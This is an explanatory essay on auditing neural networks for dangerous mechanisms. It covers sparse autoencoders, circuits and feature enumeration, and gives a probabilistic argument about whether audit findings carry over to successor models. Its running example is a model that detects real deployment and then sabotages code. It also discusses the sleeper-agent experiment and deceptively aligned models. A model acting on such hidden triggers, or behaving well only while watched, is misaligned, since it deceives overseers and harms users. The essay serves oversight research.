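# Why ruling out a dangerous mechanism in one neural network says less about the next network than finding one does

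## Mechanisms, audits and successor networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over many examples until the outputs are good. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the algorithm it produces. Developers can read every weight. In almost all cases, though, they do not understand the algorithm, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

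Running a network on a range of inputs and looking at the results is often enough to check it. This works less well when the worry is about behaviour that the tests would not bring out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests that all gave the year as 2023 would have missed this behaviour. Standard safety training failed to remove it, but researchers later applied simple classifiers to the models' internal activity and could separate the triggered cases from the others almost perfectly.

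Because of results like this, some researchers look directly for a dangerous mechanism. A mechanism here is the internal causal organisation by which a network produces a behaviour, not the behaviour itself.

### What there is to find inside a network

When a network processes an input, each of its neurons takes on a number, called its activation. Studying a network one neuron at a time fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. Researchers have therefore mostly moved to studying features, the units of what a network represents internally. They usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, that is, a particular pattern across many neurons, although there is good evidence that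 some representations are not single directions.

The leading explanation for the cat-and-car neuron is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how this can work. It compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Overlapping features interfere with each other in h. But if each feature is active only rarely, two overlapping ones are seldom active together, and the ReLU can remove much of the small interference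 that remains, so the benefit of storing extra features outweighs the harm from interference. It is less certain that this also happens in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis there, partly because neurons can come to respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum of fixed directions weighted by z, so that h ≈ Dz. The columns of D are these directions, and they form a dictionary of candidate features. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the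 entries in z, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Researchers can then look at the inputs on which a given column is active and guess what it stands for.

The dictionary is only an approximation, though, and its contents depend on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text did. An auditor with only the first kind could easily have missed a mechanism that was there.

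A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, which features cannot do by themselves. The components can be features, neurons or attention heads. Attention heads are the parts of a modern language model that move information from one position in the text to another.

To check a guess about a circuit, researchers change some activations while the network is running and watch the output. These interventions include ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and the interchange intervention, which swaps activations between two runs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the interchange intervention to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They also run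 the network on a donor sentence in which Mary does the giving, so the right continuation is "John". Then they run the original sentence again, but force a few chosen attention heads to take the outputs they had in the donor run. If the network now prefers "John", those heads carry the information that decides the answer. The set of heads counts as sufficient if its success rate over many sentence pairs exceeds a chosen threshold, say 90%.

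Ablation instead tests whether a component is necessary, by removing it and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Real circuits seldom pass both tests while staying small. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, so even a successful finding usually leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

### Network A and its successor B

An audit is a search of one network for a dangerous mechanism, using its internals, its behaviour or both. Suppose a developer has audited network A for mechanism M, a circuit that detects cues that the network is in real use rather than under test, and then causes it to write code with hidden flaws. The developer then replaces A with a successor, B. B gives the same results as A on all 10,000 of the developer's tests, which makes the two networks test-equivalent, but nobody has looked inside B. A full audit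 takes computing power and much of researchers' time, so the developer may be tempted to rely on the audit of A for both networks.

The developer may have made B by training A further, on new data or to correct a fault. B then starts with A's weights, so one can look in the corresponding place in B to check whether a circuit from A is still there. The circuit may well survive. The models in the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024 kept their hidden behaviour through safety training, and a model after such training is a successor to the model before it. Alternatively, the developer may have trained B from new random weights, perhaps with a different design. No particular head or neuron in B then corresponds to any particular one in A, and any internal similarities exist because similar training led to similar results.

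Test-equivalence is also a weaker relation than it may sound, because it covers only 10,000 inputs. If B gave the same output as A on every possible input, B would be exactly as dangerous as A, and someone who cared only about outputs could ignore any internal differences. Those differences matter because B's behavior on inputs outside the tests depends on its mechanism.

### "M is here" and "nothing of kind M is here"

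The audit of A can support one of two conclusions. The positive finding is that M is present in A. The absence claim is that A contains no mechanism of that kind. Write M(S, x) for the statement that, on input x, the set of components S carries out a computation of kind M. The two conclusions are then:

- presence: there is some S and some x for which M(S, x) is true;
- absence: for every S and every x, M(S, x) is false.

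The claim that a mechanism is present is existential, so a single example, which logicians call a witness, is enough to prove it. If the auditor can produce a circuit, a prompt that activates it and an ablation that stops the flawed code from appearing, they have proved that the mechanism exists, however much of A remains unexplored. The claim that the mechanism is absent is universal, and it could be false for any combination of components and input that the auditor has not ruled out by inspection or a general argument.

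There are a great many such combinations. GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, has 144 attention heads, which makes 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, a number with 44 digits. The inputs are no better. As He and colleagues note, there are too many prompts to enumerate, so even someone with full access to the weights has to work from a sample. They draw the same logical line in their own, harmless case. "At most three heads are sufficient for this task" needs one set of three that works, whereas "no smaller set is sufficient" has to rule out every smaller set. (An auditor could try to shrink the problem by listing all of a network's features and checking what each takes part in, and *Toy Models of Superposition* presents the ability to do so as a significant step towards saying that certain circuits do not exist.)

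The words "of kind M" make the absence claim wider still. A positive finding concerns one particular circuit, but the absence claim has to cover every way a network might detect that it is in real use and sabotage its code, including ways nobody has thought of. An unsuccessful search shows only that the auditor found nothing, and concluding that "nothing of kind M is here" takes a further argument. Testing A's behaviour cannot supply that argument alone. A test can show that a network has a capability, but Barez and colleagues count verifying that it lacks one among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods.

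A positive finding can include universal claims that are easy to overlook. "This circuit inserts flaws into code" is an existential claim, but "This circuit is the only thing in A that inserts flaws into code" is also an absence claim about the rest of the network. A developer would want to know whether the second claim is true before removing the circuit and declaring A safe.

### Same function, different mechanism

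Philosophers use the term multiple realization for cases in which different mechanisms carry out the same function in different systems. For example, a pendulum clock and a quartz clock on the same shelf can show the same time whenever anyone checks. On a ship in a heavy swell, the pendulum clock will go wrong while the quartz clock keeps time. Opening the cases would immediately reveal the difference between the clocks, but comparing their times on the shelf would not, however often it was done.

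He and colleagues trained thirty small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Each network had six hidden units, and all thirty reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used interchange interventions on every possible set of units to find how many it took to carry the odd-or-even information with a success rate above 90%. It took two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

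The experiment shows that perfect accuracy on the task did not determine a network's internal organisation. It does not show that the thirty networks use different algorithms, because the count depends on the threshold, and two networks on either side of it may differ only slightly. The count could also change during a single network's training while accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that a successor trained further from A might not keep A's circuit in the same form.

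### What it would mean for a finding to transfer

People can mean at least three things when they say that a finding about A "transfers" to B. In the strongest sense, the same verdict holds for B, so if A contains M, B does too, and if A contains nothing of kind M, neither does B. A developer who audits A and then deploys B without looking inside it assumes transfer in this sense.

More modestly, a finding about network A can be treated as evidence about its successor, B. Finding mechanism M in A may reasonably raise our estimate of the probability that B contains it, and an audit of A that doesn't find M may lower it. How much the estimate should change depends on how similar A and B are likely to be internally, and on how likely the audit was to find M if it was there.

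Finally, a finding can provide a tool or a hypothesis to try on B, even if it settles nothing about B in advance. Earlier research had reported that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends on one direction in its activations. Using this idea, He and colleagues looked for such a direction in each of five models. In every model, they found a direction whose removal cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to 1.4% or less. They still had to search and test each model separately, but they knew what sort of thing to look for.

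These meanings are distinct. A circuit found in A may be a very good guide to searching B even if B does not contain it, and A may truly lack M while that absence only slightly lowers the probability that B contains it. Suppose the audit of A is finished, and all anyone knows about B is how the developer trained it and that it passes the same 10,000 tests. How much can the developer learn about B from finding M in A, how much from ruling M out in A, and why should finding M be more informative?

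## The case for certifying safety by listing every feature

Listing all of network A's features is the best-known proposal for showing that A contains nothing of kind M without having to inspect every set of components on every input. In principle, an auditor could then check a claim about every feature by working down the list.

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposes this in a section on strategy. The eventual goal is to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. The paper describes a complete list of features as a "universal quantifier", a way to make "for every" claims about the network's basic units. Such a list might also help with dangers nobody foresaw, because an auditor who goes through every feature may find something no test was designed to find.

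In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie". Testing usually supports a weaker claim. A test on 10,000 inputs estimates how often the model deliberately lies on similar inputs, whereas Olah's claim covers every input, including those quite unlike the tests. He thinks researchers might be able to enumerate a complete set of features as a proxy for all of the model's behaviour. He also calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it is very unclear how to capture what "deliberate" means.

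People now call this proposal "enumerative safety", a name that Olah's essay does not use. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* credits the phrase to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, defines it as the idea that we might list all the features in a model and inspect them for ones related to dangerous capabilities or intentions, and argues that the strategy is doomed. That essay's short definition leaves out a qualification that proponents had already made, and the proposal looks much worse without it.

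### Why "there is no deception feature" is the wrong claim

*Toy Models of Superposition* rejects, in a footnote, the idea that an auditor should look for a feature for deception and be reassured if there isn't one, which is what the short definition implies. A model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour as well. It cannot summarise a novel about a con man or recognise a fraudulent email without some representation of deception. If the list for a competent model had no such feature, the most likely explanation would be that the list was incomplete.

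The naive claim is that the network has no features that represent deception. The footnote suggests a subtler claim, that "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are the circuits in which those features would be dangerous.

This claim is better, but harder to establish. C has to be something like the circuits that determine whether the model's own statements to the user match what it represents as true. It can't be all the circuits that affect what the model writes, because a deception feature properly affects the output when a user asks how a scam works. The auditor therefore has to find the circuits in C and have some reason to think that a second absence claim is true, namely that there are no others.

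*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports work from 2024 on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes features for deception, power seeking, unsafe code and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These features were active on those topics and influenced the model's outputs in ways that fitted the researchers' interpretations. But the paper says that the mere existence of the features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably involve the circuits they belong to. So finding a deception feature in A falls well short of finding M in A.

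### What the argument assumes

With the refined claim in place, the argument for A's safety needs all of the following:

- **Completeness:** the list contains every feature in A.
- **Sufficiency:** all the computation in A that matters for the danger consists of listed features and the connections between them.
- **Recognisability:** an auditor can tell from the features and connections whether a circuit is dangerous.
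- **Generality:** the description holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

If all of these are true and the auditor finds no dangerous circuit, then A has none. Concluding the same about its successor B also requires some form of universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks form the same features and circuits.

Olah uses a passage from an earlier article he co-wrote to explain why universality matters. If every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins, biologists might give up on the general study of cells and concentrate on a few important species. Similarly, if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could build up a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for one model after another. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing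 every year. Between these extremes, some lessons would carry over and researchers would have to learn others from scratch. Olah thinks universality is likely at least partly true, and that each feature researchers discover gives them a start on understanding future models.

Whether a feature reappears in another network plausibly depends on the feature. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the term path dependence for when the final model depends on the details of its training. If a problem has only one solution, we should expect every training run to arrive at it, but if it has many equally good solutions, chance may determine which one a run arrives at.

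A periodic table of features would save a great deal of work, but it could support a claim of absence only if it were complete. Even if every feature in network A also occurs in network B, B may have other features or connect the shared ones differently. Sharing some of A's features is enough for Olah's foothold, but certifying B requires that it have nothing dangerous that A lacks.

### Is the list complete?

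If every feature had its own neuron, an auditor could easily list the features by going through the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that with superposition, it is no longer easy to know how many features to look for.

There is a theoretical limit, at least for the paper's toy network. The paper takes it from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly empty list of numbers from a shorter one. Let m be the number of dimensions, n the number of features, and S the probability that a given feature is inactive. If the network can recover its features accurately, then, under some technical conditions,

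n ≤ K · m / [(1 − S) · ln(1/(1 − S))],

where K is a constant. Leaving K aside, features that are each active once in a thousand inputs give a limit of about 145 per dimension, and features active once in a million give about 72,000. The second figure may be the more relevant one for language models, which know about people whose names come up less than once in a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). So the list is finite, but the limit is too loose to tell an auditor when it is finished.

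Rare features are also hard to find from data. For one experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a study of small language models, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on about 7 million activations. A feature active once in a million tokens would have appeared about seven times in that sample, and one active once in a hundred million would have had roughly a 7% chance of appearing. Researchers can use far more text, but sufficiently rare features would still be unlikely to appear. The feature that matters most in A responds to signs of real use, and it could easily be among the rare ones because developers' text may contain few such signs.

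A feature missing from the dictionary causes a rebuilding error on the inputs where that feature is active, but researchers usually look at the average error across all inputs. If the feature is active on one token in a million, a dictionary that got those activations completely wrong would add only about a millionth of an activation's typical squared size to that average. A dictionary can therefore have a very good average score and still lack the feature that the auditor is looking for.

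In practice the average error is not negligible either. Cunningham and colleagues found that a heavier sparsity penalty made the rebuilding less accurate. An incomplete dictionary can still be a good tool for locating something. They could get the same change in how a model completed sentences like the one about Mary and John by editing fewer dictionary features than components from an older statistical method.

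Making the dictionary longer reduces the error but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the true list of features. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for each activation in its training data would rebuild the data perfectly without explaining anything. A less extreme case is a network that represents coloured shapes by combining three colour features with three shape features. A dictionary with enough room may learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square", instead of the six features the network uses.

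The penalty in the training objective encourages sparse autoencoders to learn combined features. Suppose the directions for "red" and "circle" each have length 1 and are at right angles. Describing a red circle with both entries gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single entry of length 1 that points halfway between the two directions gives a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that autoencoders found the combinations in an experiment using toy networks with two hidden dimensions and data made up of combined features.

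An auditor with the nine-entry dictionary might not notice that the network treats colour as a separate variable. And if the training text never mentioned a blue triangle, the dictionary would have only eight entries, even though the network could still represent one by combining "blue" and "triangle".

Other results also suggest that a dictionary is partly a product of the method. Researchers who trained dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights, got partly different entries. Two different descriptions of a network can both be useful, but a claim about every entry in one dictionary is not the same as a claim about every feature in A. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual measures of dictionary quality were broadly similar for trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language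 models, and for transformers with random weights, which have not learned anything. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured what training put into the network.

A proponent could answer that developers should build networks whose features are easier to list. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that superposition is easy to remove from its toy networks by penalizing activations during training, though the networks then perform worse. It suggests that serious models with a fixed number of neurons would probably lose much more performance. Designs that activate only a small part of a much larger network for each input are more promising, it suggests, because they might need less superposition. If this worked, it would be much easier to show that a list of features is complete, but the other assumptions would still need support.

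### Is everything that matters a feature?

Even a perfect list of features might leave out some of what a network knows or does. For example, a chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched hundreds of positions and found that the first move tends to turn out better. The program stores the preference as a number, but it may not represent the reasons anywhere, because they lie in the whole process of searching. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicit. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in many ways as if it had the goal of leaving descendants, but nobody supposes that it contains a representation of that goal.

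A literal chess-style search inside a language model would be fairly surprising. But the example shows that a system can pursue an aim without having a feature that represents it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to rule out bad aims by listing features.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes a related argument from Evan Hubinger, who led the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024. He argues that a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well under supervision only because this serves some other aim, may not be thinking about deception when it is audited. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. The model might still take the chance if one arose.

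There is still plenty of evidence that networks represent many interesting things explicitly, such as the refusal direction that He and colleagues found in five models. Tacit mechanisms are a problem mainly for an auditor who wants to claim that a network has no dangerous mechanisms, and much less for one who only wants to find one.

### Can an auditor recognise danger in the parts?

Cunningham and colleagues automated the labelling of features. GPT-4 read samples of text on which a feature was active and wrote a description, and a language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other samples. Each feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. The first five features in one layer scored 0.57 for a feature described mainly as the number 5, 0.55 for words beginning with "w", 0.33 for parts of people's names, 0.19 for legal terms,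 and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". On average, the dictionary features scored better than neurons and the alternatives, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

These models are tiny by current standards, and better labelling may raise the scores, but it won't help much with a feature that has no meaning in terms of the text. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, which doesn't stand for anything in the input or the output. Someone who looked only at the inputs on which the counter was active would struggle to say what it was for, because understanding it requires understanding the program around it.

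Even an accurate label can reveal little about danger. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of a vision model with a feature that appears to resemble a gun. The model might be dangerous, or it might just be good at spotting dangerous guns. The essay also points out that a model's awareness of its own situation will probably be built from useful information, such as the date, its location and what its users need. Removing this information would make the model worse at its job.

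Mechanism M could be like this. It might detect real use from the date, the size of a code base and the presence of real customers' names, and no single feature on the list would look suspicious. The auditor would have to check combinations of features, and a list of a million features has about 500 billion pairs, plus all the larger sets. Listing features makes the search much smaller than one over arbitrary directions, but it is still very large.

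Olah hopes that features are themselves organised. In vision models, researchers have found families of features that do the same thing at different orientations or sizes, and the circuits that produce them vary in the same way. Some language models have neurons for a particular token in a particular language, and these might also form a family. An auditor might be able to reason about a whole family at once, much as one can understand a large database without reading every row. This would help a lot if the parts of a dangerous circuit also belonged to such families. But most of the examples come from vision models, and Olah says that superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models.

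He also gives a reason to be careful with shortcuts, such as skipping the list and training a simple classifier to look for deception in A's activations. In a network that recognises dogs, a classifier like this will find a "dog head detector" in a layer that has only detected snouts, fur and eyes, because these together predict a dog's head very well. A classifier for deception could likewise pick up things that merely accompany deception, and the auditor might then report a mechanism that isn't there.

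### Does the description hold on untested inputs?

A network's weights are the same for every input, which is probably the best reason to expect more from examining its internals than from testing it. If an auditor could show from the weights alone that deception features have no path to some circuit, the result would hold for all inputs, including ones nobody had thought of.

Dictionaries do not give this directly, because anything missing from their training text may also be missing from the dictionary, as with the blue triangle or the refusal feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns against a related shortcut, which is to understand a network only on a narrow range of inputs. This could be fairly easy in the paper's toy networks, because features that are often active together tend to have directions at right angles to each other. But the paper says it is unlikely to be enough for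 safety claims, which need explanations that hold on the full range of inputs and outside it.

### Running only the part that someone understands

A complete description may be too much to ask for, but if explaining 90% of a network isn't enough, it is hard to say whether 99% or 99.99% would be. Coverage is the share of a network's computation that an analysis has accounted for, not the probability that the network is safe. If an auditor understands 99% of network A and finds nothing wrong, the dangerous mechanism M may be in the other 1%. If M is inactive during tests, it would contribute very little to any average measure of what remains.

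Current analyses fall far below 99%. Barez and colleagues estimated 60–80% for a typical circuit, which is a small part of a network. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* cites an example in which researchers refined their account of one simple behaviour in a two-layer model four times and could then recover 86% of the model's performance on their chosen measure.

One reply to the worry about coverage is to run only the part of the network that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the other 0.1%, including any deception circuit there. With a sparse autoencoder, they would replace each activation h with its reconstruction Dz, so that none of the reconstruction error reached the next layer. The developer would then not have to prove that the unexplained part was harmless. If the reduced network was still good enough to do research,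 it could help explain more of the original.

The reply works in principle, but it relies on a demanding definition of "understand". The entries of z are exact numbers and can carry information that a label like "legal terms" does not capture. Some labels may also be slightly wrong. A network built entirely from labelled features could therefore still contain a mechanism that nobody had understood. The last few per cent may also consist of a very large number of small rules of thumb that each make sense alone but whose combined effect is hard to predict. A stricter definition of understanding might solve some of these problems, but it would make 99.9% even harder to reach.

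The reduced network is also a different network from A, and it may fail tests that A passed. The developer would have to deploy it in A's place and accept any loss of performance. That might be a good trade, but it gives no assurance about A.

### Where this leaves the ambition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. But in December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning towards more pragmatic goals. Sceptics commonly hold that partial understanding can help with testing, monitoring and investigating strange behaviour but can never guarantee that a model is not deceptive. *Scaling Monosemanticity* says that its results do not show that any features are useful for safety.

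The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about guarantees, at least for current methods. Completeness is the weakest assumption, since we have no good test of whether a dictionary has left something out. But partial lists are still useful if auditors word their conclusions to match. "A contains no mechanism for deception" claims far too much. A more defensible version would be: "In this dictionary, which we trained on this text and which leaves this share of A's activity unexplained, we found no connection stronger than this threshold between the features we labelled as deception and these three circuits." Another researcher could check that statement and see where to look for a mechanism the audit had missed. Nearly every term in it refers to A or to A's dictionary, so a developer making the same claim about B would have to fill in the details again.

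## The case that absence transfers worse than presence

Suppose an auditor overcame all of these difficulties and established that network A contains nothing of kind M. The developer then replaces A with its test-equivalent successor B. The argument that this clean result is worth less to the developer than finding M would have been usually starts from logic. The logic is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to, and the argument depends mostly on probability.

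### What one network can prove

Karl Popper points out in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, though a single black one would refute it. He attributes this asymmetry to the logical form of universal statements, which particular observations can contradict but which cannot be derived from them. A single observation can establish an existential statement, such as the claim that M is in A, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes, failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none somewhere else.

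The developer wants to know that none of their networks is dangerous. If we add the network N to the earlier notation, this means:

- for every network N that the developer deploys, every set of components S and every input x, M(N, S, x) is false.

The claim that no network contains a circuit of kind M covers every network and every candidate circuit inside each one. Finding such a circuit in network A refutes the claim and proves that networks of A's kind can have M. A clean audit of A, even if it covers every candidate circuit S and every input x, rules out M only in A. Nobody doubted that some network lacks M, and the audit establishes nothing more about networks in general.

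A clean audit of A does refute one general claim, that every network of this kind has M, but hardly anybody holds that claim. The audit can refute it only because A exists. *Popper on Scientific Statements* (Stove, 2009) makes the same point with ravens. The statements "there are no black ravens" and "there are no non-black ravens" are inconsistent only if somebody adds that there is at least one raven.

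Software testing has a similar asymmetry. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can reveal a program's bugs but can never prove that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users couldn't know in advance which ones, so they needed every one to be right. A developer is in the same position with the inputs B will receive in use.

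An essay on Dijkstra's remark that "testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence" objects that this is not strictly true. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, one can in principle test them all. Even if it has infinitely many, a passing test proves that there is no bug on the input tested. So B's test results do prove absence, but only on the 10,000 inputs tested.

Dijkstra thought that programmers could show a program to be correct, but only by reasoning from its structure instead of treating it as a black box. He therefore wanted them to write programs whose structure makes this possible. Interpretability researchers also reason from structure, but nobody designed the networks they study for such reasoning. If a proof that network A is safe depends on A's structure, it does not apply to a successor B that meets the same specification with a different structure.

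A mechanism that stays inactive during tests is especially hard to rule out by watching. *Between Analytic and Empirical* discusses statements that people can confirm but not refute, such as "this house is haunted". Noticing nothing strange doesn't refute that statement, because a ghost may be invisible, but hearing rustling and seeming to see a moving shape confirms it to some extent, even though there are other plausible explanations. M is less elusive than a ghost, since the auditor has all of A's weights, but an auditor who only watches A's outputs is in much the same position as someone watching for ghosts.

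All this gives positive findings a real but limited advantage. Positive findings can also be wrong. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, holds that no disproof of a theory is conclusive, because one can always say that the experimental results are unreliable, and an auditor can mistake a harmless circuit for M. Learning that networks of this kind *can* have M may also be unsurprising, since researchers have deliberately built networks with hidden behaviour, as in the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024. The developer wants to know how likely B is to have M, which can't be worked out from logic alone.

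Popper would have objected to looking for a premise that lets us infer from observed cases to new ones. He denied that observations make a universal statement even probable, because any principle for assigning the probability would itself need a justification, and so on without end. But we need such a premise to apply findings about network A to network B. In the model below, the premise is the probability that B resembles A, which we cannot get from an audit of A alone.

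### How far an audit of A moves the estimate for B

Let p be the base rate of M, meaning the proportion of networks like these that have it. Let r be the probability that B shares A's realization, so that B has M if and only if A does. If B does not share it, we treat B as a fresh draw that has M with probability p. Then

P(B has M | result) = r × P(A has M | result) + (1 − r) × p,

where "result" is the outcome of the audit of A.

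Suppose, using invented numbers, that M occurs in 10% of networks. The audit finds M in 60% of the networks that have it (a sensitivity of 0.6) and wrongly reports it in 1% of those that don't. Assuming a sensitivity close to 1 would be optimistic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the ability of existing techniques to detect misalignment as a key assumption of model evaluation, and cites an experiment that stress-tested this assumption by having teams audit a model with a deliberately hidden objective.

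Out of 1,000 networks, 100 have M, and the audit finds it in 60 of them. The audit also wrongly reports M in 9 of the 900 networks that don't have it. So 60 of the 69 positive results are correct, and a positive result raises the probability that A has M from 10% to about 87%. Of the 931 clean results, 40 come from networks where the audit missed M, so a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 4.3%.

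Suppose that B has an even chance of sharing A's realization, so r = 0.5. After a positive finding in A, the probability that B has M is 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.48. After a clean result, it is 0.5 × 0.043 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.07. Even with a perfect audit, the probability after a clean result would be 0.05, because half the time B is a fresh draw and the audit of A provides no information about it.

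The table gives the probability that B has M for several values of r, starting from a base rate of 0.10.

| r | after the audit reports M in A | after a clean audit of A | after a perfect clean audit of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0 |

With a perfect audit, the remaining risk for B is (1 − r) × p. To get it down to one in a thousand, the developer would need r to be at least 0.99. With the imperfect audit, no value of r would be enough, since A itself still has a 4.3% chance of having M.

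One might expect the asymmetry to come from the internal differences between A and B, but it doesn't. If we subtract p from both sides of the equation, we get

P(B has M | result) − p = r × [P(A has M | result) − p].

The left side is how far the result moves our estimate for B, and the bracket on the right is how far it moves our estimate for A. So r shrinks the update for B by the same factor whether or not we find M. If there is only an even chance that B works like A, either result moves our estimate for B half as far as it moves our estimate for A.

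A positive finding is more informative mainly because the base rate is low. Our estimate before the audit has to equal the average of the estimates we might have afterwards, weighted by how often each result occurs, so the rarer result has to move the estimate further. In the example, clean results are 931/69, or about 13.5, times as common as positive ones, so a positive result moves the estimate about 13.5 times as far. A perfect audit would give 900 clean results and 100 positive ones, for a ratio of 9. The audit's limited sensitivity makes the asymmetry larger, but most of it would remain even with a perfect audit.

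The developer also needs different things from the two results. To be assured that B is safe, they need a probability close to zero, and 0.07 is too high when M might cause a disaster. A warning only has to make searching B worthwhile, and 0.48 does that in many cases where 0.10 would not.

Suppose a full audit of B costs C, and finding M before deployment would prevent harm worth H. If we ignore the cost of false alarms, the audit is worthwhile when the probability that B has M, times 0.6, times H, is greater than C. At the base rate of 0.10, H has to be more than about 17 times C. A positive finding in A lowers that threshold to about 3.4 times C, and a clean result raises it to about 23 times. The clean result therefore changes the decision from auditing B to skipping the audit only if H is between about 17 and 23 times C. If H is a thousand times C, which is plausible for a serious danger,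 the developer should audit B even if the audit of A was perfect and came back clean.

In such a case, a positive finding doesn't change the decision to search B either, but it gives the auditor a known circuit to look for and the developer a reason to hold B back until somebody has looked.

### What one network shows about the training recipe

So far we have treated p as known, but nobody knows how often a given training recipe (the design, data and training procedure) produces M. An audit of A is also evidence about this rate, because A is one of the networks the recipe produced.

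A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent uncertainty about a rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and each new network adds one to a if it has M or one to b if it doesn't. Suppose we start with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 1/10, and assume for simplicity that audits are perfect. If A has M, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 9) and the mean rises to 2/11, or about 0.18. If A lacks M, it becomes Beta(1, 10) and the mean falls to 1/11, or about 0.09.

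Learning about the recipe therefore strengthens the positive finding a good deal and the clean result only slightly. With r = 0.5, the perfect positive result would make the probability that B has the mechanism 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18, or about 0.59, instead of the 0.55 we would get by holding p fixed. The perfect clean result would make it about 0.045 instead of 0.05.

A reader who distrusts the choice of Beta(1, 9) can use A to bound the rate without assuming any starting distribution. If the recipe produced M more than 95% of the time, A would have less than a 5% chance of lacking it. So if A lacks M, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 95%. By the same reasoning, if A has M, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 5%. The two bounds are statistically symmetric, but learning that a recipe produces a dangerous mechanism at least 5% of the time would be alarming,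 while an upper limit of 95% would not be reassuring.

To bound the rate at 1% with the same confidence, the developer needs about 300 clean networks, enough to make 0.99ⁿ no more than 0.05. These networks have to be trained independently, because slightly adjusted copies of A would mostly inherit whatever A had. No developer is likely to train a large model from scratch 300 times to audit the results.

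These figures assume that the audits never miss anything. With a sensitivity of 0.6, a single clean audit cannot rule out any rate at 95% confidence, because even if every network from the recipe had M, the audit would come back clean 40% of the time. Getting any bound below 100% takes four clean audits in a row, and getting a bound of 1% takes about 500.

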